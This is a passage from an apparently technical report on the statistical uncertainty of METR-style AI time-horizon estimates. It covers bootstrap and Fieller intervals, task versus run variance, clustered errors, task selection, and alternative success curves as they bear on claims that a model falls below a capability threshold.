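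The choice matters much more when the slope is poorly known. If more than 2.5% of the refitted curves do not slope downwards, the upper limit is infinite. Fieller's interval becomes unbounded under the same condition. An evaluator who drops those fits will still get a finite limit, and a reader will not be able to tell that anything went wrong. Evaluators who publish a bootstrap interval should therefore also report the share of fits that had no usable crossing and the rule they used to handle them.

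Resampling also cannot produce a failure that was never observed. Suppose a model fails long tasks in only 3 of the 79 families. About 4.7% of the resamples will contain none of those families, and so no failures on long tasks to lower the curve at the long end. That share exceeds the 2.5% of resamples that lie above the upper limit, so these resamples can determine the limit. With failures in four families, the share falls to 1.6%. The upper limit for a suite of more than 200 tasks can therefore depend on whether a model failed long tasks in three families or four.

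### Which tasks carry the information

A run is most informative when its outcome is hardest to predict. In a fitted S-shaped curve, each run contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50% and shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. With the curve in the example, the contributions are:

| Human time for the task | Fitted success rate | p(1 − p) | Share of the maximum |
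|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 0.01 | 5% |
| 15 minutes | 94% | 0.06 | 24% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 0.15 | 60% |
| 5.7 hours | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 30 hours | 19% | 0.15 | 62% |

One task at the crossing point supplies as much information as 22 two-minute tasks. A suite of 200 tasks may therefore have only a few dozen informative ones, and these differ from model to model.

The standard errors in the example correspond to a total of 4 on this scale, the amount that 16 runs at exactly 50% would supply. But an evaluator who chose 16 tasks that all took 5.7 hours would learn nothing about the slope. They would know that the model succeeds about half the time at that length, give or take 25 points, and would have no way to convert those points into hours. The slope's variance is

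var(b) = 1 / Σ p(1 − p)(x − x̄)²

where the sum is over runs and x̄ is the average of x, with each run weighted by its p(1 − p). Estimating the slope well takes tasks far from x̄ on both sides that the model neither always solves nor always fails.

The interval in the example is lopsided because x̄ lies well below the crossing. Zero covariance between a and b means x̄ is zero, so the informative tasks are centred on one hour. The crossing is 2.5 doublings above that centre, so the evaluator is partly extrapolating. If a different suite provided the same amount of information with the same spread, but centred on 5.7 hours, Fieller's interval would run from 1.3 to 25 hours. This interval would be symmetric in doublings and would exclude the 40-hour threshold.

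Saturation removes the interval's upper bound first. As models improve, the crossing moves toward longer tasks while the suite stays the same. More of the tasks become near-certain successes, which add little information, and the tasks that are still informative are mostly shorter than the crossing. When a model solves every task, the best-fitting curve is flat at 100% and the crossing could be anywhere beyond the longest task. The lower bound remains because successes on long tasks are still evidence against a short horizon.

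Early models had the opposite problem. They failed nearly every task, so METR needed a set of very short tasks, called SWAA, to keep these models' intervals from becoming extremely wide. METR could accept low-quality tasks there because no decision depended on whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A developer whose model is near a capability threshold can't accept the same low quality in its long tasks.

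Adding longer tasks narrows the interval efficiently. Suppose the evaluator in the example adds 20 independent tasks that each take people 64 hours and runs the model once on each. If the model succeeds on two, about as many as the curve predicts, Fieller's interval shrinks from 1.7–245 hours to 2.2–17 hours. Adding 20 two-minute tasks instead lowers the upper limit only to 150 hours.

An evaluator could also skip the curve and test the model only on tasks near the threshold. With 13 independent tasks of about 40 hours each, three or fewer successes would rule out a 50% success rate at the 5% level, and a model with a true rate of 16% would score that low 87% of the time. But if four people attempt each task, timing the 13 tasks takes about 2,080 hours, a full working year for one person, not counting time spent writing the tasks or on failed attempts. Fitting a curve is popular because it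 lets evaluators use results from shorter tasks, but the estimate then depends on the curve having the right shape at lengths where there are few tasks to check it against.

### Crossings at other success rates

The formula for the crossing works at any level q:

x_q = (a − logit q)/b

A model may complete some tasks much longer than its 50% horizon. In the example, that horizon is 5.7 hours, almost three doublings short of a 40-hour threshold, but the fitted curve doesn't fall to 10% success until x = 6.2, which is 72 hours. On that curve, the model would complete one in ten tasks that take a person nearly two working weeks. Whether that matters depends on how easily someone can retry after a failure.

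Two published horizons are enough to recover the fitted curve, because it has only two parameters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, and the logit of 80% is 1.39, so the slope b is about 0.41. This curve is shallow enough to predict a 26% success rate on 30-hour tasks, so it was still far from zero at the longest lengths that METR tests. A shallow slope also magnifies noise, because an error in the log odds is divided by b to get the error in doublings. A log-odds error of 0.5 becomes 0.8 doublings when b is 0.6 and 1.2 doublings when b is 0.41.

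Because the fitted curve has only two parameters, the 20% and 80% horizons also depend on each other. If a model gets better at tasks it used to solve 20% of the time, the curve becomes shallower and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has become no worse at any task. In its notes on the measure, METR therefore warns against reading the two horizons as independent estimates and suggests a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

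A 99% horizon cannot yet be measured. The same notes estimate that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Almost all of those tasks would also have to work properly and be scored fairly. If faults made 2% of tasks impossible, success would level off at 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### METR's intervals for successive models

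The published intervals widen first on the upper side. The table gives the distance in doublings from each estimate to its lower and upper limits, calculated from METR's figures and, for Claude Opus 4.6, from Cotra's.

| Model and suite | 50% time horizon | Estimate to lower limit | Estimate to upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Time Horizon 1.1 | 2.0 hours | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 3.6 hours | 0.9 | 1.2 |
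| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier suite | 4.8 hours | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | 12 hours | 1.2 | 2.5 |

For o3 the two sides are about equal. For Claude Opus 4.6 the upper side is twice as long as the lower one.

When METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, it attributed the upper limit of 20 hours 25 minutes to limited test data, according to The Decoder. That explanation is fair, but it is no reason to ignore the limit, because the test had too few hard tasks to exclude a horizon of 20 hours. The limit is also slightly noisy. METR later published two more intervals for the same estimate of 289 minutes on the same tasks, with upper limits of about 21 hours 8 minutes and 21 hours 25 minutes. These differences are probably due to random resampling and matter only if a threshold falls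 between the limits.

Enlarging the suite in January 2026 raised Claude Opus 4.5's estimate by 11%, lowered its upper limit from about 21 hours to 12, and raised its lower limit from under 2 hours to nearly 3. Most of the narrowing was at the upper limit, as p(1 − p) would suggest, since the revision more than doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer.

The revision also provides a rough check on whether the old intervals were wide enough. METR listed horizons for seven models on both suites, and six of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals, including GPT-5's, which rose by 55%. The exception was a version of GPT-4 whose horizon dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old lower limit of 4.0. One miss in seven gives little reason to think the old intervals were too narrow, but the check is weak because the two suites share most of their tasks.

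The improvement did not last. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The central estimate for Opus 4.6 was double that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

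In January, Cotra predicted that the longest measured horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that it contains all three numbers, so it does little to settle whether her forecast was right. She still concluded that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative, which was reasonable because an estimate of 12 hours so early in the year is evidence even when it is noisy. A rule-out claim needs more than a noisy estimate, because it depends on the interval's upper limit rather than the best guess.

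The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 reflect a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026 to the regularisation in its fits. Regularisation is a penalty that discourages extreme curves, typically by pulling the slope towards zero. For a model whose crossing lies beyond the centre of the informative tasks, a shallower slope means a longer horizon, so too strong a penalty would overstate the ability of the best models in particular. Consistent with this, the correction shortened recent models' horizons. No bootstrap would have revealed the mistake, because every resample went through the same fitting procedure. The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human times. Including it widens them by 14%, according to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

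In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the model as reaching the upper edge of the benchmark's range, succeeding on some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours. In the same update, METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. A developer whose threshold is 40 hours can still use the suite to show that a model like o3 is below the threshold, because o3's upper limit is 3.4 hours. But if a model's estimate is anywhere near 16 hours, the suite can provide little more than a lower limit.

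### The tasks added in November 2026

The longer tasks in METR's November update should narrow the interval, provided that models fail enough of them and the human times are about right. Human times are harder to estimate for longer tasks. If METR assigns 100 hours to a task that would really take 50, each failure on it counts as a failure at 100 hours, and the fitted horizon comes out too long.

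The update's open-ended tasks raise a different problem, because their results aren't recorded as successes and failures. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Someone has to decide where the bar is before such a task can go on a success curve. A model close to the bar is at the most informative point of the curve, where p is near 50%, but slightly stricter judges would turn many of its successes into failures and move the crossing point.

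On another judgement task, scoring philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. Failures like these don't provide the missing upper bound on software tasks, because a model that judges arguments poorly may still be able to finish a 40-hour programming project. Matt Putz, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

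## Why the choice of tasks matters more than repeated runs

An evaluator who wants a narrower interval can add tasks to the suite or run the model more times on the existing tasks. Extra runs are far easier because nobody has to write, check or time new tasks. But they reduce only the noise from variation between runs on the same task, which near a model's time horizon is usually smaller than the noise from the choice of tasks.

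### Splitting the variance

Let p be a model's true success probability on a task, which varies from task to task. Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from some population, runs the model K times on each, and averages the results. The variance of the average is

Var(mean) = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

Var(p) is the between-task variance, the spread of the true probabilities across tasks. E[p(1 − p)] is the within-task variance, the scatter of single runs around each task's probability, averaged over tasks. K divides only the within-task variance, so more runs don't reduce the between-task part. More tasks shrink both parts. The split follows from the law of total variance, which Miller (2024) applied to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

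METR says that GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks near its time horizon, never solves another third, and sometimes solves the rest. Suppose its success rate on each task in the last group is 50%. The average across all the tasks is then also 50%, and two thirds of them lie 0.5 away from it, so Var(p) is 2/3 × 0.25, or 1/6. Only the tasks it sometimes solves add within-task variance, which is 1/3 × 0.25, or 1/12.

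With 30 such tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points. Running each task eight times cuts it to 7.7 points, and unlimited runs would cut it only to 7.5. Using 60 tasks with one run each cuts it to 6.5 points and takes a quarter as many runs as 30 tasks run eight times each.

The standard error in percentage points can be converted into an error in the time horizon. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, as in the earlier worked example, a standard error of 7.7 points at 50% success is about half a doubling, so the 95% interval is a factor of two in each direction. METR's error bars have historically been this size. If variation between runs were the only source of noise, the same 240 runs would determine the horizon to within about 18%.

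In the GPT-5 example, running 30 tasks an unlimited number of times would give the same precision as running 45 tasks once. This maximum gain, a factor of 1.5, equals one divided by the share of the variance that lies between tasks, called the intraclass correlation. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this share for 14 AI systems that each attempted a set of coding problems five times, and found a median of 0.744. At that value, unlimited reruns reduce uncertainty as much as adding about a third more problems. The median may not hold for another suite, because the share depends on the mix of difficulty in the tasks as well as on the consistency of the agent (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025).

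Repeated runs reduce the variance more when few tasks are certain successes or failures. Miller works through a case where the true probabilities of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the within-task variance twice the between-task variance. Running each task four times then halves the total variance, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. For the GPT-5 pattern, the most it can fall is one third.

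Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in current models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which tested seven models on 100 software tasks, with five runs of each. The 95% intervals for the models' scores were between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points for a rerun of the same tasks, and between ±3.3 and ±5.5 points for a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 67.3%, with an interval of ±1.9 points for a rerun and ±4.7 points for a new set of tasks.

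Miller advises against reducing within-task noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. At temperature zero, a model with a 60% chance of answering a simple true-or-false question correctly will answer it correctly every time, and one with a 40% chance never will. This removes the scatter between runs but increases the differences between tasks. In Miller's example with evenly spread probabilities, the between-task variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce it.

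### Why runs of the same task agree

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data for 26 models to check how often all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. This would happen about 60% of the time if the runs were independent and the fitted success curve gave the true probability for every task, but it happened 83% of the time. The time a task takes humans evidently leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model, so two tasks of the same length can have success rates of 100% and 0% even though the curve predicts 50% for both.

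The results differ most from the curve near the horizon. If every task there had a true success rate of 50%, only 3% of sets of six runs would be all successes or all failures. For GPT-5, at least two thirds were.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites another result from the same data, by Merlet Echavarría. The task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for a model, a 50% chance of four successes would require an 84% success rate on single runs. With a slope of 0.6, the tasks would then have to be nearly seven times shorter than the ordinary horizon.

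Some of the agreement between runs may be unrelated to the tasks. Zhao warns that runs launched together share infrastructure and may produce nearly identical output. A server fault that breaks all six runs looks like a task the model can never do, and makes the capability margin look larger than it is. Within-task noise also stops falling in proportion to 1/K, so extra runs help even less than the formula implies. Launching some of the runs on another day is an easy way to check for this problem.

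Repeated runs are still useful because they show what a model can do when someone keeps trying. In the tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 of the 100 tasks, but in all five on only 9. Counting only its best run on each task would raise its score from 67% to 81%. For dangers where someone can retry, the higher score is closer to the one that matters, and calculating it requires more than one run per task.

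However, even many runs cannot establish what share of problems a model could ever solve. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, shows that the results give a useful lower bound on that share, but that the upper bound stays close to 100% even if the model failed some problems in every run.

### Tasks that succeed and fail together

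Dividing Var(p) by n assumes that each task is a separate draw. When tasks come in families, one family that happens to suit a model raises several results at once. Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, allow for this by adding a term to the usual squared standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the model's average score on task i, s̄ is its average over the suite, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks in the same family. If scores on related tasks tend to fall on the same side of s̄, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

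Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Its 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

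Related tasks can reduce precision just as much in small suites. Suppose the 30 tasks in the GPT-5 example form ten families of three, and the true success probabilities within a family have a correlation of 0.5. With eight runs of each task, the standard error rises from 7.7 points to 10.7, which is higher than it would be for 30 unrelated tasks run once each.

METR groups its tasks into families of 1 to 20. When it fits the success curve, it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This stops a large family from dominating the estimate. The square-root rule is a compromise and is not based on a measurement of how similar the tasks are.

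Tasks can also belong to the same family without a label in the data to show it. Only 17 engineers wrote the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, but the intervals are calculated as if the tasks were independent. If one engineer's way of setting or grading problems suits a particular model, the interval of ±4.7 points is too narrow.

How an evaluator should resample tasks depends on how a new version of the suite would be built. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) distinguishes several cases for coding benchmarks whose tasks come from multiple software repositories. If the tasks are independent, the evaluator can resample them all from one pool. If a new version of the benchmark would keep the same mix of repositories, the evaluator should resample within each repository. If tasks from the same repository share features that make their results correlated, the evaluator has to resample whole repositories. METR's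 hierarchical bootstrap follows this last pattern, with task families in place of repositories.

### The suite's own average and the population's

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes a model's true average on the tasks in a benchmark from its average over a wider population of tasks. A benchmark score can estimate either one. Enough runs will determine the benchmark average as precisely as anyone likes, but the population average would remain uncertain even if an evaluator knew the model's exact success probability on every task in the benchmark, because the tasks outside it might be different.

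In a simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds in 48% of its runs. The standard error is 2.0 points for the average on those 20 tasks and 7.3 points for the average across the population of tasks. An analyst who treats the 400 runs as if each were a separate task gets 2.5 points, which understates the standard error for the population by a factor of 2.9. More runs on the same tasks would keep shrinking the analyst's figure but barely reduce the true uncertainty about the population.

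The table shows the same three calculations for the GPT-5 example. Pooling gives the right answer for the population only when each task is run once.

| Tasks and runs | Standard error for these tasks | With all runs pooled | For the task population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 1 run each | 5.3 points | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |
| 30 tasks, 8 runs each | 1.9 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 60 tasks, 4 runs each | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
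| 240 tasks, 1 run each | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found that, in the study of 14 coding systems, pooled intervals were typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the existing ones.

When METR changed its testing software, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon changed by only 7%, from 289 minutes to 270, even though the upper limit of each interval was about 12 times the lower limit. The two results were close because the model attempted the same tasks both times. METR noted that its intervals overstate the noise between runs for this reason.

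A capability margin has to include the variance between tasks, because a capability threshold normally concerns what a model could do outside the test. Ye recommends the narrower interval, which leaves this variance out, when the benchmark itself is of interest, as when someone compares two models on the same problems or audits a fixed bank of test questions. A repeat of such an evaluation would use the same problems, so the spread between them isn't sampling noise.

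A framework could avoid this by defining the threshold as a score on a named suite. The developer could then use an interval that accounts only for the noise between runs to show that its model was below that score. But somebody would still have to justify the choice of score, and uncertainty about the tasks would affect that justification.

### What population a hand-built suite samples

All of this assumes that the suite is a random sample from some population of tasks, but no hand-built suite is. No list exists of all the tasks that matter for dangerous AI research or cyberattacks, so evaluators write the ones they can think of, score and afford to build. METR (2026) acknowledges that the distribution behind its suite is "not super well-defined". Its staff mostly build tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in a year or two, which they accept may introduce selection bias.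 Vrdoljak and colleagues went further and selected their final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models.

A sceptic can argue that a 95% interval has no meaning here, because the 95% refers to repeated samples and nobody can say what another sample would be. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which gives advice on evaluating language models that screen abstracts for systematic reviews of the scientific literature, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that a tester who has results for every abstract in a review has the complete population, so sampling error is meaningless. Anyone who still reports an interval should say which population it refers to. Results from a capability suite are complete in the same sense, since the model attempts every task in it.

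On this view, the interval can even mislead readers. If evaluators leave out a kind of task at which models excel, every resample leaves it out too, and the 95% label makes the result seem more reliable than it is.

An interval is still worth reporting because the test is meant to measure the skill behind the score, and developers don't care about these 228 tasks in particular. Miller explicitly assumes that the questions come from a hypothetical, infinite, unseen population, because this makes it possible to study that skill. Another competent team with the same brief would have written different tasks, and the best available evidence of how much that would have changed the result is how much results vary across the existing tasks. Resampling the tasks also shows whether the result depends on a handful of them, even without assuming a population.

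The defence is convincing for wide intervals and much weaker for narrow ones. If the horizon crosses the threshold when a few task families are left out and a few others are counted twice, the test is too fragile to support a rule-out claim, whatever the population of tasks. A narrow interval shows only that more tasks of the same kind would give a similar answer. Milletarì and Kundu likewise call independent draws a modelling assumption and warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. A developer with a narrow interval still has to argue separately that its tasks resemble the dangerous activities of concern.

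Evaluators could make the population of tasks less hypothetical by specifying in advance which activities, task lengths and tools the suite should cover, having several teams write more tasks than needed, and choosing among them at random. The interval would then describe sampling from a real pool, although writing the specification would still require judgement. After enlarging its suite, METR said the work had highlighted how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure.

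### How far estimates have moved

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is the clearest case of an estimate that is sensitive to a few tasks. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, and a model could in principle have seen them in training, so METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This increased its margin below a 40-hour threshold from 1.7 doublings to 2.5.

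Almost all of the fall came from RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks in machine learning. Opus 4.5 had solved one of them every time. On the other four, its success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate, since all five tasks involve optimising something and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work. It suspects the fall simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

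The lower figure is well within the published interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. This is to be expected if each RE-Bench task is a family of its own, as the task names suggest, because the number of times these tasks appear in a resample would then vary widely. Resamples would contain five copies of them in total on average, and about 97% would contain between one and nine.

Excluding public tasks is a reasonable precaution against memorisation, but here it also removes research engineering tasks. Success on those tasks is the most important evidence for a threshold on automated AI research, one of the main dangers. A developer that reported only the private-task result would gain 0.7 doublings of margin from the exclusion. It would be better to report both results and base the decision on the smaller margin, unless there is evidence that the model had memorised the answers.

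A test suite can have very few tasks near a model's horizon. A critic of METR's original suite counted 14 tasks that take people 1 to 4 hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for much of 2025. With GPT-5's mix of results, 14 tasks give a standard error of 11 points even after eight runs of each. The critic also pointed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was 59 minutes. It solved about 60% of the tasks of 1 to 2 hours and none of those of 2 to 4 hours. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, so the model may have failed them because of their subject rather than their length. If so, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity, perhaps without having the suite in mind.

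One of the main developers of METR's measure conceded part of this in January 2026, writing that the number of tasks had originally been fine but was becoming a problem because the suite lacked tasks longer than two hours. The developer's defence was that the suite's main purpose had been to estimate the long-run trend. Horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, so a twofold error for one model hardly changes the slope. That is a good answer for forecasters, but an AI developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that model's horizon.

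METR's January 2026 revision of the suite changed some margins considerably. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring was faulty. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55%, which put it 3.5 doublings short of 40 hours instead of 4.1, although the model had not changed. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell, so the revision did more than make the whole suite easier or harder. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to noise between runs, and less to the new testing software.

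### Why comparisons between models are more precise

When critics complain about the width of the intervals, METR staff reply that much of the error is common to all models, so part of it cancels in a comparison. For two models A and B, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B stand for the estimated horizons in doublings, and the covariance measures the error they share. If both have a standard error of s and their errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is s√(2(1 − r)).

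Suppose s is half a doubling, so the 95% interval for either horizon alone is ±1 doubling, or a factor of two each way. With a correlation of 0.8, the interval for the difference between the models is ±0.6 doublings. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference is as uncertain as either horizon alone, and with a lower correlation it is more uncertain. One METR researcher told critics that differences between models are generally significant. The developer who wrote in January was more cautious and called the error bars for comparisons only "a bit smaller", which would fit a correlation somewhat above 0.5.

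On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the benefit of comparing models task by task varies from pair to pair. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 20.8 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1. Combining their separate intervals would give an uncertainty of about ±6 points, but comparing them task by task gave a range of 16.9 to 25.3, or roughly ±4. Opus 5.5 scored only 3.6 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a task-by-task range of −1.4 to 9.7. These two models, the top scorers, had low scores on different tasks. The correlation between their task scores was 0.42, and on 14 tasks they differed by 40 points or more.

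Errors from the choice of tasks cancel least between models of very different ability. On METR's original suite, GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and on the enlarged suite it was 59 times as long. An unusual selection of short tasks affects GPT-4's estimate but barely changes GPT-5's, because GPT-5 solves nearly all of them.

Errors from the choice of tasks can cancel when two models are compared on the same suite, but not when a model is compared with a fixed threshold. A threshold of forty hours is not estimated from the suite, so there is no covariance to subtract. If the long tasks are unusually hard and two models' horizons both come out half a doubling too short, the comparison between the models is unaffected. But each model's margin below the threshold is half a doubling too large, and a developer relying on either margin would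 be too confident.

A developer can recover some of the cancellation by comparing its model with another model on the same tasks. It might claim that its new model is no more capable than one that has been public for a year without serious harm. Extra runs reduce the standard error more in this comparison than for a single model's score, because the between-task variance that the two models share largely cancels. If both models have GPT-5's pattern of results on 30 tasks, and their true success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8, going from one run to eight cuts the standard error of the difference from 8.8 points to 5.4. For a single model's score, the same change cuts it from 9.1 to 7.7. The claim works best for small or specialised models. The developer of the most capable model has no suitable reference, because every model with a year of public use is weaker than its own.

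## Errors that resampling the tasks does not capture

METR's hierarchical bootstrap resamples task families, tasks and runs, but keeps the same human time for each task and the same formula for converting human times into success rates. If either is wrong, every resample repeats the error, and the interval can be narrow but centred on the wrong horizon. In March 2026 METR published an analysis by Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, of how much the human times and the formula affect horizon estimates. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was the longest at the time and the least constrained by the test data.

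### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

METR's success curve rises very close to 100% as tasks become shorter, but real models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. These failures strongly affect the fit because METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. A result to which the curve gives probability p adds −ln p to the misfit. One failure on a task with a fitted success rate of 99.9% therefore adds 6.9, about as much as ten failures on tasks with a fitted rate of 50%.

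A shallower curve reduces this misfit because it predicts more failures on short tasks. It still has to fit the results on tasks of medium length, so it also predicts more successes on long tasks. A strong model's 50% crossing is among these long tasks, so it moves towards even longer ones. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so few results constrain the long end of the curve.

Barry demonstrated the effect by changing every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to a little over 2 hours. Those figures imply that the slope steepened from about 0.41 to 0.65 and that the fitted success rate on a 40-hour task fell from 33% to about 20%. A developer that fixed its model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, and changed nothing else,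 could therefore widen its margin below a 40-hour threshold by 0.4 doublings. Of the models Barry checked, only Opus 4.6 was this sensitive.

The regularisation mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 also acted through the slope. Until then, METR's program did not simply maximise the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the results are under the curve. For each model it maximised

C · (log-likelihood) − β²

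with C set to 10. The second term is the penalty on steep slopes. Besides lengthening the 50% horizons of strong models, it shortened those of weak ones, whose crossings are on the other side of the pivot, and it lowered 80% horizons generally. METR's fix was to raise C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it negligible.

By luck, the mistake made margins look too small for the strongest models, which is the safer direction. A mistake that made the curves too steep would have made those margins look too large.

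### Other curves for the same results

Barry fitted 11 alternatives to the corrected curve, most of them chosen to be less sensitive to odd failures on easy tasks.

| What changes | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| All models share one slope | Logistic curve with a fixed slope |
| Success never quite reaches 100% | Logistic curve multiplied by 0.995; the same curve with correlated runs |
| The S-shape has another formula | Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% slowly; Weibull curve, from the study of survival times |
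| Surprising results count for less | Logistic and Cauchy curves fitted by least squares |
| There is no fixed formula | Local regression, monotone spline, isotonic regression, rolling average |

For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. Most other models varied less. The alternatives tended to shorten recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and lengthen their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. A 35% cut would reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7.8 and widen its margin below 40 hours from 1.7 doublings to 2.4. Barry did not spend long on each method and warns that some may contain mistakes.

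Barry compared the curves by how well they predicted results they had not been fitted to. For each model and task family, Barry refitted the curve without that family's results and then predicted them. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because near-copies of those tasks would have stayed in the data. The logistic curve with one shared slope had the smallest error on both of Barry's measures. The noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model apparently outweighs the benefit. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 12 measures, and the shared slope beat METR's standard curve on 11.

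That is a good reason to prefer the shared slope for most purposes. Working back from Barry's figures, it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12. The case is weaker for a rule-out claim, because the test averages over the whole suite, and only about one task in seven takes people 8 hours or more. A curve can do better on the test without being accurate near a 40-hour threshold. The shared slope, about 0.58, is also an average over older models, while Opus 4.6 on its own has a slope of 0.41. On 40-hour tasks, the shared slope predicts a success rate of 21%, and the model's own slope predicts 33%. If Opus 4.6's success rate really does fall more slowly as tasks get longer, the 21% figure is too low and makes the model look safer than it is. No task in the suite is long enough to check this.

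### Why equal doublings can be unequal gains

All of METR's horizons rest on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide, using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can bend but never falls as tasks get longer. All models share f and β, but each has its own α. Barry had tried a monotone spline, but it did not outperform the shared slope. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was probably because each model had its own spline.

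They also fitted a more elaborate version based on item-response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the value f gives for its length. The model also allows for similar results within a task family and among runs of the same task.

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

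A straight line cannot fit the flat stretch, where difficulty barely depends on task length, and a small error in the curve there moves the crossing point a long way. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Both of their statistical models predicted left-out task families better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. The advantage is clearest when they pool results across AI models, because most comparisons for a single AI model are too noisy to be conclusive.

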